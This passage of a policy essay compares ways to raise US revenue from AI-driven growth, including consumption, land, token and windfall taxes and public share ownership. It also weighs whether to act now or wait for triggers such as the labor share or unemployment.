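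A government that owned AI companies might also hesitate to regulate them. Zuckerman (2026) suggested in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* that Anthropic and OpenAI may want public investment as insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and weak profits. A fund that invested passively across the whole stock market would make such reluctance to regulate less likely, though politicians could later change its rules.

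### What each source of revenue would do for the debt

The table compares when the money would arrive, whether it would grow with AI profits and how it would respond to falling prices.

| Source | Before the boom is certain | As AI profits rise | If prices fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumption tax | Large revenue | Grows only when owners spend | Follows spending, while the debt stays fixed |
| Land tax | Moderate revenue | Grows if land values rise | Probably holds up better than most |
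| Corporate tax | Some revenue | Grows, after companies use up past losses | Falls with profits |
| Capital gains tax | Some revenue | Grows when owners sell | Falls sharply, because the law measures gains in money |
| Tax on computing equipment | Some revenue | Follows investment, not profits | Falls with equipment prices |
| Token tax, percentage of price | Little revenue | Follows sales | Falls unless use grows enough |
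| Token tax, fixed sum per token | Little revenue | Follows use | Holds up if use does |
| Windfall clause | Nothing | Grows once profits pass the threshold | Profits may never reach a threshold fixed in money |
| Public shares | Little cash unless the government sells | Grow in value | Lose value relative to the debt |

Only a broad consumption tax could stabilize the US debt at a modest tax rate before AI profits arrive. It would also tax AI fortunes later, when their owners spend them, except for money spent abroad.

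A fixed tax per unit protects revenue best when prices fall, but it can become excessive. A tax of 10 cents per million tokens is 10 percent of the price when they cost $1, but 100 percent if the price falls to 10 cents. A tax on data centers' electricity use, which Senator Elizabeth Warren supports, might avoid this problem, since AI's demand for power tends to keep electricity expensive.

Most of the American bills would do little to reduce the debt even if they raised large sums, because their sponsors have already promised the money for other uses. Casar's bill would pay for jobs in construction and care, and Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) listed dividends and housing among the uses of Sanders's fund. These bills would help the budget only by replacing spending that the government would otherwise have borrowed to fund.

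Congress has not passed any of these bills. France and Britain introduced taxes on some digital services in 2019 and 2020, but aimed them at businesses such as online marketplaces, not at AI models. Many American laws favor the AI industry. Ramzanali listed state sales tax exemptions and local property tax reductions for data centers, and the federal deduction for equipment.

### Acting now or waiting for a threshold

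Dynan and colleagues recommended considering policies that would be useful in several scenarios, such as a small program for displaced workers or modest public purchases of shares, which the government could expand later. Waiting would let Congress target its response more precisely, but the response could come too late. When Chinese imports eliminated American factory jobs in the 2000s, much of the policy debate came only after the damage was entrenched. And if AI makes the owners of capital much richer, they may become powerful enough to block higher taxes.

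Reason Foundation's *A ‘compute tax’ is the wrong answer* argues that tax policy should stay flexible because it is too soon to know which large changes are desirable. Gordon and Patel complain in *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That’s Already Here* that lawmakers are choosing taxes before deciding what they want to achieve. Neither objection applies well to a small VAT meant to stabilize the debt, because its purpose is clear and the United States would need the revenue even if AI fell short of expectations.

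Rules that take effect automatically are a compromise. Dynan and colleagues suggested that the government could start buying shares once capital's share of income passed a set level, but the shares might be expensive by then. If their price had tripled, the same money would buy a third as much of each company. A threshold therefore suits a tax increase better than a share purchase, although owners who saw it coming could move their capital first.

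The choice of measure used to trigger a policy also matters. The US labor share was falling long before modern AI, so a threshold just below today's 52.8 percent could start an AI policy for reasons unrelated to AI. An unemployment threshold like the one in Casar's bill would raise the tax in any ordinary recession. It would also miss people who stop looking for work. In Dynan and colleagues' most disruptive scenario, unemployment rises by 2 percentage points, but labor force participation falls by 4.

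Tying tax cuts or new benefits to real growth would be especially dangerous when prices are falling. If Congress promised them whenever real growth reached 6 percent, it would have to provide them even if falling prices kept the debt ratio from improving. Tying them to nominal GDP growth would be safer.
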